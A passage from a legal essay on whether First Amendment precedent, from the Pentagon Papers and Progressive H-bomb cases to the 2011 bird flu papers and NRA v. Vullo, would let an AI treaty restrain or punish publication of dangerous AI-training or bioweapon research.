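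Hughes also listed exceptions. In wartime, a government could stop people from obstructing recruitment or publishing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops. It could also act against obscenity and against incitement to violence or to the overthrow of the government by force. None of these exceptions applied to Near, so the list was not part of what the Court decided, but judges have used it as a starting point ever since.

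The troopship example matters most for research. An enemy who learns when a troopship will sail needs only a submarine in the right place to sink it. The training paper is useless without chips, data and much further work. The weapon paper is closer to the sailing date, although its reader would still need a laboratory, materials and the intent to kill people.

### Nine opinions on the Pentagon Papers

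The Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), four days after hearing it, ruling six to three for the newspapers. In an unsigned opinion of only a few sentences, the Court held that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying a prior restraint. All nine justices also wrote separate opinions, and no majority explained what would meet that burden.

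The standard that lawyers now quote comes from an opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart was convinced that the government was right to want to keep some of the documents secret. But he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Mark and Scher attribute the standard to the Court's unsigned opinion, which does not contain it.

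Stewart's test got only two votes, but three other justices demanded at least as much, for a total of five. Justices Hugo Black and William O. Douglas would have allowed practically no order against a newspaper. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the endangering of a troopship at sea. A trial judge today would almost certainly use Stewart's test, but the Supreme Court could change it without overruling a majority opinion.

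Supporters of an AI treaty might quote part of Brennan's opinion. He was willing to assume that the power of modern weapons could justify suppressing, even in peacetime, information that "would set in motion a nuclear holocaust," and many supporters fear a disaster on that scale. But he also refused to allow any restraint based on "surmise or conjecture." He complained that the government had argued throughout in terms of what "could" or "might" happen, which is also how people usually phrase forecasts about superintelligence.

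The government's case in 1971 was also weak because no statute authorized the order it wanted. Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out that Congress had refused to give the President this power, and White left open whether an "express and appropriately limited" authorization would change his view. Congress could include such an authorization in the act implementing an AI treaty. That would answer Marshall's objection, but the government would still need evidence of harm, because a statute cannot lower the First Amendment's standard.

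### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 the managing editor of The Progressive, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details of an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written it to show that official secrecy kept citizens from debating nuclear weapons, and he said he had used only unclassified sources. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

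The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless officials have declassified it. Such data is "born secret." Three days before the ruling, Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that the government therefore did not have to show that it had classified Morland's information or that anyone had leaked it. The act forbids people to disclose restricted data if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it lets the government ask for a court order.

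Judge Robert Warren granted the order in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. He also accepted that some of the information was public. But after reading sworn statements from experts, including the physicist Hans Bethe, he found that the article contained vital concepts that were not yet public.

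Warren thought Morland's skill in selecting and combining facts mattered too. He recalled that the physicist G. I. Taylor had worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. He also recalled that a French team in the 1930s had overlooked a simple point about chain reactions, and no other physicist noticed the error for about a year. A single idea could save a weapons programme a lot of time. Only five countries had built a hydrogen bomb in the 26 years since the first one, and Warren concluded that the article could help a medium-sized country build one faster.

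He then considered the "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but people could later correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." He likened the technical details to troop movements in wartime, and saw no reason why the public needed them to debate nuclear policy. He thought the Pentagon Papers were different because they were historical, threatened little more than embarrassment, and fell under no specific statute.

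Warren found that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage" to the United States, which is nearly Stewart's wording. But the damage he had in mind was that other countries would build the bomb faster, and in his more specific findings he wrote only that the article *could* help them do so, whereas Stewart required damage that would *surely* follow. When Warren weighed his two possible mistakes, he was in effect multiplying an uncertain probability by an enormous loss. That is a reasonable way to think about catastrophes, and supporters of an AI treaty reason similarly. But as a rule for censorship it has almost no limit, because even a tiny probability will seem to be enough when the possible loss is everyone's life.

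### How the case ended

The lawsuit set off a search for the secret. Joe Manning, a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter, spent a week in public libraries and then published an article on thermonuclear weapons. *The Progressive*'s editor, Erwin Knoll, told an audience in June that the court order barred him from saying whether Manning had got it right, according to a recording from MPR (1979), the Minnesota radio network.

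The magazine asked Warren to lift his order. He refused in a secret opinion that the defendants could not get permission to read, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources for the hydrogen bomb secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway.

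Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, set out the secret in a letter to another senator. The Madison *Press Connection* published it in full on September 16. By then the court record contained more than 25 earlier publications and broadcasts on the subject, according to the magazine's own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*. The government gave up on September 17. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the government had left open the possibility of prosecution, but it never prosecuted anyone. Knoll put the magazine's legal costs at $150,000. Morland's article appeared in November.

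The appeals court set aside Warren's order without deciding whether he had been right. His opinion, like Judge Patel's encryption rulings, binds no other judge. The First Amendment Encyclopedia says it still provides precedent, but that is true only in the sense that lawyers can cite it as an example. The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can make privately created information secret from the moment it exists.

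### The training paper and the weapon paper in court

To block publication of the training paper, the government would have to argue that someone would use its method to build a more capable model, that the model would cause a catastrophe by escaping human control or helping an attacker, and that nobody would intervene in time. Other parts of the treaty would weaken this argument. If inspectors can enforce a cap on training runs, a reader of the paper cannot lawfully or easily build the dangerous model, so the harm is not immediate.

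The government would answer that publishing a method makes the cap permanently less protective, because developers can then do more with the same number of operations. That is a good argument that the damage is irreparable, but it does not show that the damage is direct or immediate, and Stewart required all three.

The government would have a much stronger case for an order against the weapon paper. Building a hydrogen bomb takes a national industry, but making a pathogen might take only a small laboratory. The government would still need to prove that the steps work, that they are not already public, and that someone could and would follow them. A judge could also limit the order to the dangerous steps and let the biologist publish the rest, as the Department of Energy wanted to do with Morland. A limited order would be of little help with the training paper, because its purpose is to publish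 the method.

Redaction may protect less than it did in 1979, because current AI models can search and combine public sources far faster than Manning could in a library and might be able to fill in some of the missing steps. The government would have to test whether they can before telling a judge that deleting a page would prevent harm.

### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher suggest that Congress follow the model of the Atomic Energy Act and authorize an agency to classify sensitive AI research, including work by private companies and universities. They accept that enforcing such a law against an unwilling author would be a classic prior restraint, and that the government would need hard evidence. The hydrogen bomb's destructive power was not in doubt in 1979, but Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, found no comparable demonstration for AI and warned that there might be none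 before the Supreme Court ruled on the law.

They also point out that a classification stamp does not by itself restrain a publisher. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the newspapers got them, and the restraint began only when the government went to court. But this would give an AI researcher little protection if the statute made publishing classified work a crime. Most researchers would check with the agency first, and a system in which authors must ask an official before publishing is in practice a licensing system, which would need the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*.

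The reply to the demand for hard evidence is that waiting for it could be fatal. Governments usually regulate a technology after a disaster. The United States, for example, created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher argue that society can recover from accidents like that, but might not from a system more intelligent than people.

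This is a strong argument for acting early, though not necessarily by censoring papers. Congress can limit training runs based on a reasonable forecast of harm, because courts review limits on conduct less strictly than limits on speech. Courts demand near certainty of harm before stopping speech, partly because governments tend to overstate the danger. Erwin Griswold, who argued the Pentagon Papers case for the government, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any sign that their publication threatened national security.

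Secrecy has sometimes worked, however. From 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others held back several papers on nuclear fission, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. According to Mark and Scher, withholding that measurement may have changed the course of the German programme. This supports the government's fear of the training paper. But Szilard's colleagues withheld their work voluntarily, in a small field where few others could have repeated it. Many more laboratories now study how to train AI models efficiently, and one of them might find the same method within months.

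An AI version of the Atomic Energy Act would also be harder to draft. A physicist usually knows whether a paper is about bomb design, but methods for training AI more efficiently overlap with ordinary mathematics and computer science, so an author might not realize that an idea was secret from birth. Congress would need to define the restricted information narrowly and provide a fast way to declassify results. The 1954 act required officials to encourage the spread of scientific information as well as to protect secrets.

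The act also barred most exchanges of restricted data with other countries until an international arrangement provided effective safeguards against destructive uses. Its drafters planned to relax secrecy once such an agreement existed. The draft AI treaty would make secrecy part of the agreement, so an American court could not expect it to be temporary.

### Punishment after publication

Congress would have more room to punish authors after publication than to block publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice White voted for the newspapers but wrote that he would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions under some espionage laws on facts that would not justify an order in advance. A prosecutor has to prove guilt to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, and readers get the information in the meantime. That access is also a drawback for an AI treaty, because a later conviction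 would not remove readers' knowledge of a method.

The First Amendment still limits these laws. In *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a newspaper for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public significance unless the punishment is needed to further a state interest "of the highest order." Preventing mass deaths would qualify, but the government would have to show that the punishment served that purpose.

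One federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), already makes it a crime to teach people how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute information about it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the offender must either intend the information to be used in a federal crime of violence or know that the recipient intends to use it that way. The Congressional Research Service also notes that free speech concerns helped delay the law over three Congresses, even though a Justice Department report had found that terrorist "cookbooks" were easy to obtain.

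The biologist who wrote the weapon paper would probably be innocent under this law, because publishing for colleagues is not intending a massacre, and the biologist does not know of any particular reader who is planning one. The case against the computer scientist would be even weaker, because a way of training language models is not information about making a weapon of mass destruction. To punish either one, Congress would have to require less than criminal intent, perhaps by borrowing the "reason to believe" wording of the Atomic Energy Act. The statute would become harder to defend the further Congress lowered the intent requirement.

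A lawsuit over three murders shows how much a publisher's intent can matter. In 1993 James Perry killed a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland, after the woman's former husband hired him. Perry had followed instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual from Paladin Press, and the victims' families sued the publisher. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. The judges compared the book to aiding and abetting a crime, and refused to treat it as abstract advocacy. Paladin later settled. But to get an early ruling on the constitutional question, it had agreed that it intended to help criminals and had in fact helped Perry, a concession no scientific journal would make.

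The law professor Eugene Volokh doubts that legal protection for speech should depend on the author's intent. In a 2005 article on "crime-facilitating speech", he pointed out that a text has the same effect whatever its author intended, and that juries often have to guess at that intent. Honest writers who fear a wrong guess may say less than the law allows. Most information that helps criminals is also useful to other people. For example, chemists, novelists and police officers all have reasons to read about poisons.

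Volokh would generally protect such speech, but would let the government punish it in three situations:

- the speaker tells a few people who the speaker knows are likely to use the information for crime;
- the information has almost no lawful use, as with a stolen password;
- the information could contribute to extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

The weapon paper could fall under the last exception even if its author meant well. Whether the training paper does depends on a disputed forecast. If more efficient training leads to a catastrophe, the harm is as serious as any Volokh had in mind. But the paper would also make translation software and medical models cheaper, and it would contribute to a disaster much less directly than a recipe would. Volokh's exceptions are also a proposal, and no court has adopted them as a whole.

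### Secrecy agreements

The government can avoid many of these difficulties if the author has promised to keep quiet. When Frank Snepp joined the Central Intelligence Agency in 1968, he agreed not to publish anything about it without permission. He later published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. Although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information, the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over all his profits from it in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). The justices reasoned that he had violated the agency's trust, and that the agency needed to review such books because an author might not recognize what was dangerous to reveal.

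An agency carrying out an AI treaty could ask for similar promises from its own staff, from inspectors, and from company engineers who receive classified intelligence. *Snepp* would give officials a strong case against the computer scientist if the scientist had learned of the training method in a government laboratory, but very little against a professor who had invented it at home. A law requiring every AI researcher to sign such an agreement would amount to a publication ban, because the professor would get no government secrets or job in return.

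Companies can also bind their own employees to secrecy. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not excuse newspapers from paying damages after they broke a promise to keep a source's name secret. Courts can likewise enforce ordinary confidentiality contracts between an AI company and its employees. A treaty might therefore achieve part of its aim if companies chose to keep their most powerful training methods secret.

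### Conditions on government money

Officials can refuse to fund research they consider dangerous, such as work on more efficient training, and they can end a grant when a project moves into a forbidden area. They have less freedom to control what grant recipients say outside the project. In a 2013 ruling on HIV funding, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require American groups to adopt a policy against prostitution in order to get grants. The Court said Congress can set the limits of a programme it pays for but cannot use the money to control speech outside it.

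It is less clear whether the government can restrict publication of the funded research itself. Stanford University won a government contract in 1991 to study an artificial heart device, then lost it after refusing a clause that let officials block publication of preliminary results. A federal trial judge ruled for Stanford. He thought the clause was far too vague, since officials could use it against findings that might have "adverse effects" on their agency. A condition that named particular methods in advance and covered only work paid for by the grant would be easier to defend. The biologist, who probably depends on public grants, might have to accept such a condition, while a computer scientist at a well-funded company could turn the money down.

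A 1985 presidential directive also remains influential. It provides that the results of federally funded fundamental research should circulate freely wherever possible, and that officials should use classification if national security requires control. This pushes agencies to decide whether to classify the work before it begins, when the scientist can still decline it.

### The bird flu papers

The closest real example of the weapon paper dates from 2011. Two teams with American government funding, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed between people. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*.

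In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the American government, asked both teams to publish their general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The board had no power to order this. The journals agreed to wait while officials looked for a way to give the full results to scientists who needed them. Officials found no workable way to do this, partly because export controls might have applied once the details were no longer going to be published.

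The board reconsidered in March 2012, after receiving revised manuscripts. Fouchier had explained that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. Members also heard that health officials could use the mutations to watch for dangerous strains in the wild. They voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and twelve to six to support Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

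The authors had to wait several months, but the delay gave other experts time to challenge the board's first assessment, and nobody had to go to court. A similar request might work for a dangerous AI paper if the journal and the authors took the risk seriously. It would be less effective for the training paper, because computer scientists often post their work online without waiting for a journal, and an author who left out the details of the method would have nothing left to publish.

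### When a request becomes a threat

The board stayed within the First Amendment because it only gave advice. Officials may try to persuade a publisher, but they may not coerce one. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had met executives at Lloyd's and offered to overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the association's rights, even though she never censored it directly.

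To decide whether an official's request was persuasion or coercion, courts look at its wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took it as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. The biosecurity board had no authority over *Science*. If the head of a funding agency had called Fouchier's or Kawaoka's university and mentioned its other grants, that would have looked much more like Vullo's meeting.

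AI companies are especially vulnerable to this kind of pressure. If an agency that approves large training runs asks a company to withdraw one of its researchers' papers while the company's next application is pending, the company could read even a polite email as a threat. The agency could reduce the problem by having a separate advisory board make such requests in writing and state that a refusal will not affect any application.

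The researcher might have trouble proving coercion if the company complied. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a case against federal officials partly because social media companies often had their own reasons for removing posts. An AI company also has reasons to keep a better training method secret, so the researcher would need evidence that the company planned to publish until the agency called.
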